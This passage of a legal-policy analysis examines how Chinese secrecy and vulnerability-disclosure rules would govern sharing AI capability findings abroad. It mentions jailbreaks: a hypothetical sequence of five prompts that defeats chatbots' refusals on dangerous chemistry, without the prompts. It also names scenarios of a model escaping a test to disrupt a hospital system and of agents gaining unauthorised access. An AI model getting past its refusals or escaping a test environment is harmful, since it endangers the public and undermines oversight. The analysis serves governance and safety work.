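The tool consists of the model and the software, instructions and test data engineers have built around it to search for flaws. It keeps its value after makers repair the flaws it finds, because it can look for new ones. Losing it could therefore reduce China's technological competitiveness as well as its defence capacity. Its settings and methods fit the entry for key technical know-how in Article 19 of the 2015 Provisions.

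The Chinese military was interested in automated hacking tools well before today's AI models. CSET's *Robot Hacking Games* describes Chinese competitions for software that finds, exploits and repairs flaws automatically. A team from the army's National University of Defense Technology won the first one in 2017, and the military began running its own in 2019. If the military commissioned an AI tool for this work, the separate rules on defence science would probably apply.

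A private company could argue that its tool is a trade secret. This argument is stronger for a tool it sells to banks to check their own software than for one designed to break into other people's networks. Officials could not classify general methods that other researchers have already published.

| Finding | Main argument for secrecy | Main argument against | Could officials make it secret? |
|---|---|---|---|
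| General score | It shows what a state hacking team could do, or exposes a real network that the test copied | It names no flaw, and others may be able to repeat the test | Usually not |
| Unrepaired flaws | An attacker could use them at once, or the state could lose the use of them | Users stay exposed if the maker is not told | Yes, until repair |
| Tool | It can keep finding new flaws | It may be a trade secret or rest on published methods | Yes, if it is new and effective |

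As with weapons findings, these judgements assume a catalogue entry or a ruling from a secrecy authority.

### The 2021 rules on vulnerabilities

China restricts the sharing of security flaws mainly through the Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products (the 2021 vulnerability rules). Three agencies issued them on 12 July 2021: the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the Ministry of Public Security (which runs the police) and the Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator). The rules took effect on 1 September 2021. *Cybersecurity 2026*, a guide for practising lawyers, lists them among China's current cybersecurity rules (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026).

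The rules cover both hardware and software. The maker of a product must report a flaw in it to the industry ministry's sharing platform within two days, according to *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, a summary by Duan and Xie (2021) for the law firm Han Kun. The maker must also check and repair the flaw, and tell the supplier if it is in another company's component.

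Accounts differ on whether an outsider who finds a flaw has the same duty. Schneier (2021), in *China Taking Control of Zero-Day Exploits*, reproduces a news report that anyone in China who finds one must tell the government. Paganini (2021), in *Chinese government issues new vulnerability disclosure regulations*, applies the two-day deadline to independent researchers too. But according to Duan and Xie, the rules only encourage outsiders to report, and The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* also applies the Article 7 duty to vendors. Duan and Xie's account is probably the better guide to the text because it is the most detailed.

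In practice, a laboratory would be unwise to treat reporting as optional. In December 2021, Chinese regulators suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for failing to report a flaw in Log4j, a widely used foreign program for keeping logs. Cary and Del Rosso infer from this that researchers must also report flaws in other companies' code.

Anyone who finds or collects flaws must follow several limits on publication. They:

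- may not publish a flaw before the maker has taken steps to repair it, unless they assess the need with the maker and report to the industry and police ministries, which then handle publication;
- must publish a remedy or precaution at the same time as the flaw;
- may not publish details of flaws in networks and systems that operators are currently using;
- may not exaggerate the danger, or publish or supply tools made specifically for exploiting flaws;
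- need the police ministry's approval to publish during major national events.

The rules also forbid them to give undisclosed information about a flaw to any overseas organisation or individual other than the product's maker. *China's Zero-Day Pipeline*, by the US security company Recorded Future, describes this as a ban on disclosure to foreign entities and omits the exception for the maker.

### Sharing limits without a secrecy designation

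These rules apply to a flaw whether or not anyone has designated it as secret. A Chinese laboratory with a list of 40 unrepaired flaws in foreign products could report each flaw to the company responsible for the product, but it could not send the list to AISI or a university abroad, even if officials agreed that the list was not a state secret. The ban on sharing a flaw ends when the flaw becomes public.

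Breaking the ban carries a lighter penalty than leaking a state secret might. According to Duan and Xie, an organisation that refuses to correct a breach, or whose breach has serious consequences, faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, and the person in charge faces a fine of 5,000 to 50,000 yuan. Regulators can also suspend the organisation's business or revoke its licences, which would probably deter a large laboratory more than the fine.

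The rules do not restrict everything a laboratory learns about hacking. A model's score of 3 in 10 on an invented network reveals nothing about a flaw in a real product, so the ban on overseas sharing should not cover it. If the attached logs showed the model using an undisclosed flaw in real software, the laboratory would have to remove those parts before sharing the logs overseas. The position of a tool for finding flaws is less clear, because the same program can help a maker repair its product and help an attacker break into it. The ban on supplying tools covers those made "specifically" for harmful use, so a laboratory could argue that its tool was made for repair.

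It is also unclear whether the rules cover weaknesses in AI models. A model is software, so a prompt that gets past its refusals could count as exploiting a flaw. If so, a Chinese researcher who found such a prompt could tell the model's developer but could not tell a foreign testing institute until the prompt was public. On a narrower reading, the rules cover only flaws that let someone break into or disrupt a computer system, and giving bad answers is not such a flaw.

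### Do reported flaws reach the Ministry of State Security?

If the state uses reported flaws for spying, officials have a reason to keep them from the makers of the affected products. The 2021 vulnerability rules do not name the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. But in a 2024 interview with The World, Cary compared the system to the United States ordering companies to report flaws to its civilian cybersecurity agency, then telling the CIA and the NSA to partner with that agency.

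Cary and Del Rosso used official documents and membership lists to trace where the reports go. The industry ministry must pass them to the police ministry and to the national computer emergency centre, CNCERT/CC. The centre runs a database whose partner organisations receive data on flaws. Those partners include the Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security's 13th Bureau and a company that has worked for the army.

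A researcher who follows the government's advice may also be reporting directly to the intelligence service. Duan and Xie list four platforms to which the rules encourage people who find vulnerabilities to report, including the China Information Security Assessment Center's database, known as CNNVD. According to Cary and Del Rosso, the Ministry of State Security runs this database.

The evidence that the ministry uses the flaws is less direct. In 2017, Recorded Future's *China’s Ministry of State Security Likely Influences National Network Vulnerability Publications* compared when CNNVD and its US counterpart published flaws. CNNVD was usually faster, but not always, and the company concluded that the ministry was probably checking serious flaws for use in its own operations before publication. Cary and Del Rosso report that CNNVD's monthly reports now go back only to November 2017, the month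 the study appeared. They take this as a sign that the ministry removed older records after the study exposed it.

CNNVD also has partner companies, which must supply a minimum number of flaws each year to keep their status. There were 15 in 2016 and 151 in 2023. Cary and Del Rosso calculate from the membership requirements that the companies provide at least 1,955 flaws a year, at least 141 of them critical. These figures are not a count of actual submissions. Cary and Del Rosso consider it almost certain that the ministry evaluates the flaws for offensive use.

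A fall in published flaws is harder to interpret. The emergency centre's database for industrial control systems, the computers that run factories and power stations, published a few hundred flaws a year from 2018 to 2020 but only ten in 2022. *China vulnerabilities as a strategic resource* (2024), by the security company Intrinsec, treats a drop in the centre's figures as a sign that the government is exploiting flaws strategically. But the 2021 vulnerability rules restrict publication before repair, so the centre may have been waiting for repairs. Cary and Del Rosso think this likely, although they also suspect that makers of industrial systems were not receiving the reports, because otherwise the makers would have repaired the flaws and the centre would have published them. An unnamed foreign company told them that it was reporting its own flaws to China and hearing about far fewer from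 Chinese researchers.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) states without qualification that the ministry exploits flaws submitted to the government. The commission is a US government body, so its report is not neutral confirmation, but it is consistent with the private research. The only Chinese reply known as of October 2026 came from the emergency centre, which referred Cary and Del Rosso to its press releases when they asked for comment.

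There is strong evidence that the Ministry of State Security can receive many reported flaws, and fairly good evidence that it considers them for its own operations. None of this evidence concerns flaws that an AI model found, and it does not show that officials designate reported flaws as state secrets. They may seldom need to, because the industry ministry's database does not publish flaws and the 2021 rules already bar finders from telling most people abroad.

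### Secrecy clauses in the newer cyber rules

China's legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law on 28 October 2025, effective 1 January 2026. Article 1 of the amended law, in JETRO's translation, lists national security among the law's purposes. An official could cite it to show that a serious cyber finding bears on national security, but it does not make any finding secret. Under Article 77 of the original 2016 law, networks that store or process state secrets also had to comply with the secrecy laws. The amended law probably keeps this clause, which covers the protection of networks and gives officials no new power to classify a laboratory's findings.

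Under Section 13 of the incident reporting measures that took effect on 1 November 2025, incidents that involve state secrets follow the competent agency's rules instead of the ordinary reporting procedure (English version by CBL Translations). The clause changes who receives the report but does not determine whether the incident is secret.

Most AI tests would not be incidents. In published answers to reporters' questions, the Cyberspace Administration defined an incident as an event that harms networks, systems or data and has a negative effect on the state, society or the economy. A model that finds a flaw in a laboratory's own copy of a program does no such harm. If the model escaped the test and shut down a hospital's booking system, the hospital would have an incident to report. Section 13 would then matter if the hospital's records or the test itself were classified.

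### A flaw in foreign software

Suppose a private laboratory in Shanghai tests its own model on a Monday, and the model finds a serious flaw in email software made by a Canadian company. Chinese businesses use the software, but the laboratory sells no product that contains it.

If nobody designates the finding as secret, the laboratory may tell the Canadian company that same day. It should also report to the industry ministry, given what happened to Alibaba Cloud. Even if the laboratory tells only the company, the ministry may still learn of the flaw, because a foreign company that does business in China must report flaws in its own products within two days of learning about them.

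The laboratory is not allowed to tell AISI, or a Canadian university that uses the software, about the flaw until it is public. It could probably tell them that its model had found a serious flaw in a widely used program, as long as it gave no details that would help them identify the flaw.

Suppose the laboratory believes the flaw may be a state secret but finds no catalogue entry for it. The procedure for unclear matters can take about four weeks, and the laboratory could not safely tell the Canadian company during that time. The flaw would remain unfixed, and anyone else who found it could use it against Chinese businesses as well as foreign ones.

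| Recipient | No designation | After designation |
|---|---|---|
| The Canadian maker | At once | Only with official approval |
| The industry ministry | At once, through its platform | Only staff among the permitted readers, through a secure channel |
| A foreign institute or university | Once the flaw is public | Only with official approval |
| The public | After repair, together with the remedy | After declassification |

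Once a finding is designated a state secret, a laboratory can no longer rely on the most important exception in the 2021 vulnerability rules, the one for makers. Those are ministry rules, so they cannot override the State Secrets Law.

Timing also matters. If the laboratory told the Canadian company about the flaw on Monday and officials tried to designate it as secret on Tuesday, the company would already know. The laboratory could argue that the flaw could no longer be controlled and so could not be designated. But if it had known on Monday that the flaw probably met the harm test, investigators could ask why it had not protected the finding first.

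Officials could reduce the damage by designating only the tool as secret. The Canadian company needs to know where the flaw is and how to reproduce it, but not which model found it or how the engineers set up that model. If officials named the tool's settings as the secrecy point and did not designate the flaw, the laboratory could send the company an ordinary report on Monday. This would not suit an intelligence service that wanted to use the flaw, because the company would then repair it.

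## What would designation mean for sharing a finding abroad?

A Chinese institute can legally send a designated finding abroad if officials approve. The secrecy level determines who must approve, and other rules restrict how the institute sends the finding and what the recipient may do with it. Anyone who sends it without approval risks disciplinary action or, if the act is a crime, prosecution.

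### Who has to approve?

Article 32 of the 2015 Provisions applies when someone needs to provide a science and technology secret during scientific exchange or cooperation with a foreign party.

| Level | Who must approve |
|---|---|
| Secret | The department in charge of the field, either central or provincial |
| Highly secret | The central department in charge of the field |
| Top secret | In principle, nobody may provide it. If there is a real need, the central department must consent and the science ministry must then approve |

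The Chinese side must also sign a confidentiality agreement with the recipient. The department that approved the exchange must file a record with the science department at its own level of government within 10 working days. This filing is only a notice, so Article 32 doesn't require the institute to wait for it. But the article sets no deadline for the approval, lists no grounds for refusal and doesn't identify the department in charge of AI.

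A foreign university or company, not just a government, could receive a secret under Article 32 as long as it signed the agreement.

Because a file is classified at the highest level of anything in it, an institute might get approval more easily by leaving out the most highly classified material. Suppose a test report is secret except for an appendix of harmful answers, which is highly secret. The full report would need a central department's approval, but a provincial department could approve a version without the appendix.

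The institute then has to deliver the finding. Article 28 of the State Secrets Law forbids using post, courier or freight to send a document or disk containing a state secret out of China, and it makes no exception for approved exchanges. Someone would have to carry the finding abroad with official permission or send it through a channel that meets the secrecy rules. The implementing regulations also forbid taking top secret documents out of the country unless other state rules allow it. If officials agreed to share a top secret finding, they might have to invite the foreign recipients to read it in China.

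### What did the 2024 revision change?

The State Secrets Law no longer specifies who can approve an exchange, according to the side-by-side comparison cited earlier, NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets*. Article 30 of the 2010 version required a confidentiality agreement and approval from the relevant department of the State Council or of a provincial government. Article 37 of the 2024 version only requires organs and units to follow "relevant state provisions".

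For science and technology secrets, these provisions probably include Article 32, since the 2015 Provisions appear to still be in force. But officials can now change which bodies give approval by issuing new rules, without asking the legislature to amend the law.

Article 37 also covers more recipients than its 2010 version, which applied to secrets provided in "foreign exchanges and cooperation" or to foreign staff who needed them for work. The new version applies to secrets provided to any recipient outside the border (境外), or to organisations that outside parties have set up inside China. It therefore covers a foreign university's office in Beijing as well as its main campus. The 2015 Provisions already covered some of these cases, because Article 35 requires the same approvals for using a classified result in a joint project with a foreign company in China.

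The term 境外 generally includes Hong Kong. For example, the China Securities Regulatory Commission's 2023 note on revised secrecy rules for companies listing abroad describes both Hong Kong and the United States as 境外 markets. A laboratory in Shenzhen would therefore probably need approval to share a secret finding with a university in Hong Kong.

The 2024 implementing regulations restore part of what was removed from the law. Article 44 requires organs and units to review and assess the proposed exchange, sign a confidentiality agreement and make sure the recipient follows the secrecy requirements. The 2014 regulations had no such article. But Article 44 does not name an approving body or set a deadline either, and it refers to "state secrecy provisions" for the procedure.

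### How long might approval take?

Rules for another sector, surveying, give some idea of what designation would mean. The city government of Panjin has posted the *对外提供涉密测绘成果管理办法*, which sets out how to give classified surveying results to foreign organisations, individuals and foreign-invested companies. The copy is undated but cites the surveying catalogue of June 2020, so the rules must be later. They are valid for five years and may have expired.

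Under these rules, the applicant submits up to eight kinds of material, including background on the foreign party, an explanation of why it needs the secret and a draft confidentiality agreement. The natural resources ministry or its provincial counterpart then has 20 working days to decide and can take 10 more. It must also consult the military, which does not count towards the limit, so an application could take six weeks plus the time for that consultation.

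The reasons for refusal would be a bigger problem for a warning about AI. Officials must refuse if:

- no government body has approved the wider exchange or cooperation;
- the purpose is unclear, or the material does not match it;
- providing the material may endanger national security and interests;
- existing material that is not secret would meet the need.

A laboratory that unexpectedly discovered a danger and wanted to alert a foreign institute would fail the first condition unless the two already had an approved project. It would also have to show that an unclassified warning was not enough. The applicant must recover the material within six months of the exchange ending. This requirement makes sense for a map but less so for a warning, because the recipient would still know the contents after returning it.

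Although these conditions do not apply to AI findings, they show how officials have filled in a procedure that the higher-ranking texts leave vague. The surveying rules also mention that the state secrecy authority separately requires the approval and the agreement to be filed with the local secrecy department within 10 working days. An AI laboratory might have to do this too.

According to the China Securities Regulatory Commission, the 2009 rules on overseas listings covered how Chinese companies could give classified or sensitive information to foreign regulators. The Commission later revised the rules with the finance ministry, the state secrecy authority and the archives authority, partly to support closer cross-border cooperation. A similar procedure could let Chinese AI laboratories answer questions from foreign testing institutes, but the 2015 Provisions contain nothing so specific.

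### What changes for ordinary research?

Article 30 of the 2015 Provisions bars science and technology secrets from all open exchanges, including lectures, study visits, joint research, exhibitions, publications and anything posted online. Article 31 also bars anyone from sending such secrets over the internet, discussing them in private correspondence or processing them on an ordinary computer. A researcher therefore could not email a secret test score to a colleague abroad, even if the colleague promised to keep it confidential.

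The ban on internet transmission also limits testing. If officials designate a set of prompts as secret, researchers can no longer type them into a chatbot on another company's website, because that would send the secret over a public network. They could still run the prompts through a downloaded model on a computer approved for classified work.

Designation also affects a researcher's other work. Under Article 29, people who handle science and technology secrets must go through a secrecy review before they publish a paper, apply for a patent or take part in an academic exchange. The article does not limit the requirement to papers about the secret itself, so a chemist who spent one month on a classified AI test might need a review for an unrelated paper. The chemist must also report to the employer's secrecy office before any foreign cooperation or business activity.

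For a classified project, the institution must also do its own review. Under Article 34, the project should not, in principle, employ people from outside the border. An institution that needs a foreign specialist must apply for approval. This makes it harder to have a foreign expert check a result before anyone relies on it.

People in classified posts also need approval to go abroad, and Article 45 of the State Secrets Law requires officials to refuse if they believe the trip would endanger national security or cause major losses to national interests. Under the implementing regulations, the employer's personnel and secrecy offices first give their opinions. Travellers must receive secrecy training before departure and report on their circumstances while abroad. A tester could miss a foreign workshop because approval arrived late.

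These restrictions continue after someone leaves the job. Article 46 of the law provides for a cooling-off period (脱密期) during which the person may not take a job or go abroad in breach of the rules. The employer sets the length of this period. When it ends, the person can travel and work more freely but must still keep the secrets. A foreign institute that hired a former Chinese tester would gain the tester's general skills but could not lawfully obtain the finding from them.

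### Do the rules on scientific data matter too?

Some restrictions apply to data that nobody has designated as secret. The State Council's *Measures for the Management of Scientific Data* (2018) cover data from research and testing, which would include the scores and chat logs from many AI tests. The measures mainly concern government-funded work, but Article 3 extends them to anyone in China whose data activities fit their terms.

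Government-funded data is open by default, but under Article 25 researchers should not openly share data related to state secrets, national security, the public interest, trade secrets or privacy. If such data needs to be provided, someone must first review the purpose, the recipient's qualifications and the arrangements for secrecy. Test logs on weapons questions clearly relate to national security, so an institute would have to do this review even if it did not consider the logs a state secret.

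For data that are state secrets, Article 26 requires the institution to describe the type, scope and purpose of the data, get approval from the government department that manages its scientific data, and sign a confidentiality agreement. These steps overlap with Article 32 of the 2015 Provisions, and one application might satisfy both articles if the same department administers both.

WilmerHale's *China Expands Access To Scientific Data Domestically* (2018) warns of "potentially severe restrictions" on exporting scientific data. The warning fits Article 25, whose categories are broad. Article 14, on foreign journals, is milder. When a journal requires the data behind a government-funded paper, the authors must give the data to their own institution before publication. Article 14 does not require them to get the institution's permission to publish, but receiving the data gives the institution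 a chance to object.

### Can a foreign warning become a Chinese state secret?

Secrecy can also restrict a finding that comes from abroad. Item 3 of Article 13 of the State Secrets Law covers secrets that China has a duty to another party to keep. If a foreign government told a Chinese ministry in confidence that a Chinese company's model gives working advice on making a nerve agent, the ministry could designate that warning as a Chinese state secret.

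Article 13 still requires that a leak may harm China's security or interests, so the duty of confidence is not enough by itself. But an official could easily argue that a leak would damage foreign relations, since the other government might stop sharing such findings. Information covered only by an ordinary confidentiality agreement between two companies would be much less likely to meet this test.

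This protection could encourage a foreign government to share a sensitive finding, but it could also keep the finding from people who need it. Under Article 39 of the 2025 Designation Rules, organisations outside the permitted group may see a secret only with the consent of the body that designated it. If the ministry did not include the model's developer in that group, the developer would need separate permission to see the finding about its own model.

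The sender can reduce this risk by stating its expectations in the warning. It could say that the ministry may tell the developer at once and that confidentiality ends after 90 days or when the developer has fixed the problem. Chinese officials can match either end point, because Article 32 of the 2025 Designation Rules lets them set a secrecy period in days or, if they cannot fix a period, a condition for release. If the sender asked only for "confidentiality", officials might choose the usual ten-year maximum for the lowest level of secrecy.

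If China designated a foreign government's warning as secret, a Chinese official who replied with a summary of it would be providing a secret to a foreign recipient. Article 37 has no exception for the government that supplied the information. Officials would presumably treat that government as a permitted reader, but it would be safer for the two governments to agree on this before the first exchange.

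### Could a Chinese institute lawfully send a warning?

A hypothetical case shows how much of a finding could still be shared abroad. A provincial institute discovers that a sequence of five prompts makes two chatbots, one from a Chinese company and one from a foreign company, answer dangerous chemistry questions. The foreign chatbot normally answers 6 of 200 test questions (3 per cent), but answers 124 (62 per cent) after the five prompts. The institute's engineers write a filter that they expect to block most of these answers.

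The institute uses authority from a provincial department to designate the whole finding as secret for ten years. It lists the Chinese company among the permitted readers, and the company repairs its chatbot within two weeks. The institute now wants to warn the government AI institute in the foreign company's country.

| Route | What the foreign institute could receive | Where delay arises |
|---|---|---|
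| Marking secrecy points | The chatbot's name, the conclusion, the score and the general idea of the filter | Revising the designation and reviewing the new document |
| Summary without marked points | General advice that reveals nothing about the finding | Little delay |
| Early declassification | The conclusion and score, then the prompts once they are harmless | The decision to declassify, which has no fixed deadline |
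| Approved exchange | Everything that officials approve, including the prompts | Approval, the agreement and secure delivery |

#### Marking secrecy points

The institute could revise its designation and mark only the prompts, the question list and the harmful answers as secrecy points. A new document that left these out should not be secret, but the institute would still have to review it before sending it abroad.

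This could take only a few days, because the institute made the designation and could revise it. If a ministry had designated the finding, the institute would have to ask the ministry and wait for an answer. Marking the points at the start would avoid this step.

The foreign institute would learn that a serious weakness exists and how well it works, but not how to reproduce it. It could warn the company, which could then search for the weakness. Since the Chinese institute ran its tests on the company's website, the company's records probably contain the five prompts. The Chinese institute could help the company find them by giving the dates of the tests, but an official might reasonably object that this would reveal the secret indirectly.

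The Chinese institute would also struggle to confirm that the foreign company had fixed its chatbot, because it could not enter the secret prompts again. It would have to rely on the company's own tests.

#### Writing a summary

The rule on derived designation in the implementing regulations also covers summaries, so it largely prevents anyone from sending a short summary abroad while the designation stays unchanged. If the whole finding is secret, the sentence "five prompts defeat this chatbot's refusals" is also secret, even though it contains none of the prompts.

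The institute could still send general advice that does not draw on the finding, such as a reminder that attackers often spread a dangerous request over several messages. But the foreign institute probably knows this already, and it could not tell that the reminder was a warning. A summary of the finding is useful only if the conclusion is not secret, either because officials marked secrecy points that exclude it or because they declassified it.

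#### Declassifying the finding early

The institute could argue that publishing the conclusion and score would do no harm, which is one ground for early declassification under the 2015 Provisions. Article 42 of the 2025 Designation Rules also requires officials to promptly declassify a matter that needs to be widely known by the public. This rule would help the institute if, for example, thousands of schools used the chatbot.

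Releasing the prompts would be much harder to justify. Publishing them before the foreign company repairs its chatbot would help attackers. Publishing them later would do less harm, but the company may need the prompts to make the repair. Early declassification therefore works better for telling other laboratories about the weakness after the repair than for getting it fixed.

The institute can make the decision itself, and so can its superior. It must keep a written record and, unless it formally publishes the finding, notify the permitted readers. It must also carry out another secrecy review before publication. If nobody raises the matter, the finding might wait until the next annual review of secrets. Officials at another body who think the finding should be released can suggest this to the institute or its superior under Article 22 of the implementing regulations, but they cannot release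 it themselves.

Declassification would not remove every restriction. The 2021 vulnerability rules might still keep the prompts from the foreign government's institute until they were public.

#### Getting approval for an exchange

Only an approved exchange could get the prompts to the foreign institute while they are still dangerous. Because the finding is classified at the lowest level of secrecy, a provincial department could approve the exchange. The institute could then reproduce the result, check whether other models have the same weakness and test the company's fix.

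However, if the confidentiality agreement allowed only the foreign institute's staff to read the prompts, the institute could confirm the danger but could not tell the company how to remove it. The agreement would need to name the company as a recipient, and the Chinese department would have to approve that too. A foreign public body might also refuse to sign if the agreement conflicted with its duties to publish information or warn people at home.

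If the department worked to the surveying timetable, a decision could take up to six weeks, not counting any consultation with the military. Negotiating the agreement and arranging secure delivery would take more time. Governments could shorten the process by agreeing on a standard contract, permitted recipients and a secure channel before anyone has a finding to share, perhaps through a forum such as the US-China dialogue on AI. Officials would still have to approve each secret or a defined group of secrets, unless they also changed the approval rules.

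The institute could combine routes by marking the secrecy points and sending an unclassified warning within days, then applying to share the prompts. The foreign company could start looking for the weakness while officials considered the application. If the finding were highly secret, the institute could send the same warning just as quickly, but only a central department could approve sending the prompts.

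## What do China and other governments do in practice?

The Chinese evaluations, official statements and press reports described below contain no example of officials designating an AI capability finding as secret. Court decisions or notices from the secrecy authorities might record one. But even a thorough search that found nothing would prove little, because a body that designates a science and technology secret reports it to the science departments and not to the public, and the permitted readers may not tell anyone else.

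Published findings are better evidence, because they at least show what officials tolerate.

### What have Chinese institutions published?

In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which assesses AI models for seven kinds of risk, including cyber attack and biological and chemical risks. It tested models from American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic as well as Chinese ones such as DeepSeek. The tests followed a framework that the laboratory had written with Concordia AI, an independent AI safety organisation.

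The framework sorts models into three zones. Green-zone models are suitable for routine use with monitoring, yellow-zone models need stronger safeguards, and developers should suspend work on red-zone models or withdraw them. The laboratory put no model in the red zone for any risk, and none in the yellow zone for cyber attack. For biology and chemistry, it could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone, and it called for more detailed work before anyone made stronger claims.

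The cyber result is out of date, since by April 2026 a US model had completed a simulated attack on a company network in British tests. But the biology result is still relevant to secrecy. A state-backed laboratory published this worrying conclusion about both Chinese and foreign models more than two months after the 2025 Designation Rules took effect, so Chinese officials do not keep every unwelcome finding about weapons risk secret.

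The laboratory's February 2026 update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), added 17 difficult scenarios to PACEbench, its set of tests for autonomous cyber attacks. It also introduced a method for repairing software flaws automatically, in which one side attacks a system and the other defends it. The laboratory has thus published the conclusion, much of the test method and a remedy, which are three of the six parts of a capability finding. Officials would find these parts the hardest to classify. A careful laboratory would withhold the working prompts and dangerous answers even if no secrecy law existed.

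Other state researchers also publish in this field. Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) set out an evaluation of frontier AI risks in *ForesightSafety Bench*. Most of them work at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance or at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the country's main state research body. Unlike a private company, the academy clearly has secrecy duties.

Private developers have also begun to describe publicly how they manage such risks. Z.ai, whose GLM-5.2 model the US government tested in July 2026, worked with Concordia AI on the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which covers models that anyone can download. A framework of this kind sets out how to handle findings rather than reporting them, so its publication is weaker evidence about secrecy than the Shanghai tests are.

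All these publications are limited as evidence because any that were blocked would not be among them. Most also concern models that foreign researchers can test for themselves, and the exclusions in the 2015 Provisions are strongest for such models. They therefore provide little evidence about what would happen if a Chinese laboratory found that an unreleased Chinese model gave beginners substantial help with a weapon.

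### What do official documents say about sharing?

China's main statement on international AI policy is the Global AI Governance Action Plan, which the government released at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025. It calls for governments to share information about AI safety risks and threats and to develop ways to respond to emergencies. It has no clause on state secrets, so it neither exempts AI warnings from secrecy nor reserves the right to withhold them.

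The AI Safety Governance Framework is a more technical document from Chinese standards and cybersecurity bodies. Its first version, from September 2024, proposed that developers and service providers report and share information about threats. The second version, from September 2025, lists the risk that people will use AI to gain knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. Chinese officials have therefore publicly identified the risk that findings about AI and these weapons would describe.

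Neither document is law, so neither can override the State Secrets Law. A researcher who wanted to warn a foreign institute could cite the Action Plan as evidence that sharing is government policy, but an official could reply that the policy applies only to information that is lawful to share. The documents would help more in a dispute over whether to declassify a finding, because officials then have to judge whether publication would harm the country's interests, and the government has said that sharing serves those interests.

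### The dialogue between the United States and China

The US and China held talks on AI risk in Switzerland in 2024. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that, according to people who attended, the Chinese side treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the discussion to US export controls. In November 2024, the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Interest in an emergency channel revived in 2026, after Anthropic's Claude Mythos model alarmed both governments.

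China and the US began a new round of AI talks in September 2026. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry confirming that the first dialogue took place under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led it. Days later, President Trump and President Xi met in Washington, and both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for incidents.

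Their statements are nearly identical. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a report by the staff of ChinaTechNews.com, quotes both.

| Point | White House, 25 September | Chinese government, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
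| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence". The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). China's foreign ministry was more guarded. It said it "respects the US side's wording", in a statement quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The Chinese text kept the ordinary term for AI.

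#### What would the channel carry?

The passages that set up the channel do not define an "incident". An AI agent breaking into a hospital's computers would be one, but the channel might not cover a capability finding, such as a laboratory's discovery that a model could carry out such a break-in but had not done so.

Public comments suggest that China and the United States are thinking mainly about incidents. After the September talks, Bessent described a hotline for AI safety incidents and said he wanted a shared understanding of the main risks, such as out-of-control agents and attacks by non-state groups, according to Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country would probably trigger a notification. He added that each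 government would first need to require its companies to report serious incidents.

The most detailed Chinese source is an article by Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to the state broadcaster. The article, which Wallstreetcn republished as *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, draws on conversations with people close to the US–China AI talks. It proposes that the two sides agree on how to grade AI risks, which incidents to report and how quickly, what information to share, and what happens if one side fails to report. It argues that without such reports nobody can build up a record of cases and learn how the risks develop. It does not discuss what to do if the information is a state secret.

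The two governments could share more through the dialogue than they do through the channel. In November, Bessent said that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. These are test methods, which are easier to share lawfully than any other part of a finding, including the results. A Chinese official who wanted to share a designated score would still need one of the lawful routes for sending a warning, because a joint statement by two governments does not declassify anything.

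Triolo also told VOA that how long the channel lasts will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. A precise incident report could reveal which systems an AI agent entered, and the other side's intelligence service could use that. A vague report would be safer to send but might not help the recipient tell an accident from an attack.

#### Did the November exchange take place?

Trump and Xi discussed AI in November, but it is unconfirmed whether officials held the separate session they had planned. Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* reports that on 8 October a foreign ministry spokeswoman declined to give a date for the session and referred a reporter to the department responsible. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that Bessent later said the two sides would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi were to meet.

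The presidents met there on 19 November. China's account of the meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent said the next day that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, does not mention a session of the dialogue or any exchange of test results.

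The officials' session may have been due a week later. An undated article in Taiwan's United Daily News, *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, gives the date as the 27th, evidently of November. A caption published with Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece in the Chinese magazine Caixin on 24 November, still described the next dialogue as scheduled for that month. The US wording, "by November", might allow Washington to count the Shenzhen summit as the exchange.

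### Do travel limits on AI researchers rest on secrecy law?

Researchers also share findings in person, so travel limits can restrict sharing even when nothing is classified. In May 2026, Bloomberg reported that Chinese agencies had begun requiring top AI staff at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before going abroad. The report, which The Straits Times ran as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter, who described the aim as protecting China's technology. It does not cite secrecy law.

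In September, Bloomberg reported that the limits had grown to cover some families. According to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026), the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives also need approval if the executive's work is "paramount to state security". State security covers much more than state secrets. A company founder's skills and contacts could matter to it even if the founder has never seen a classified document.

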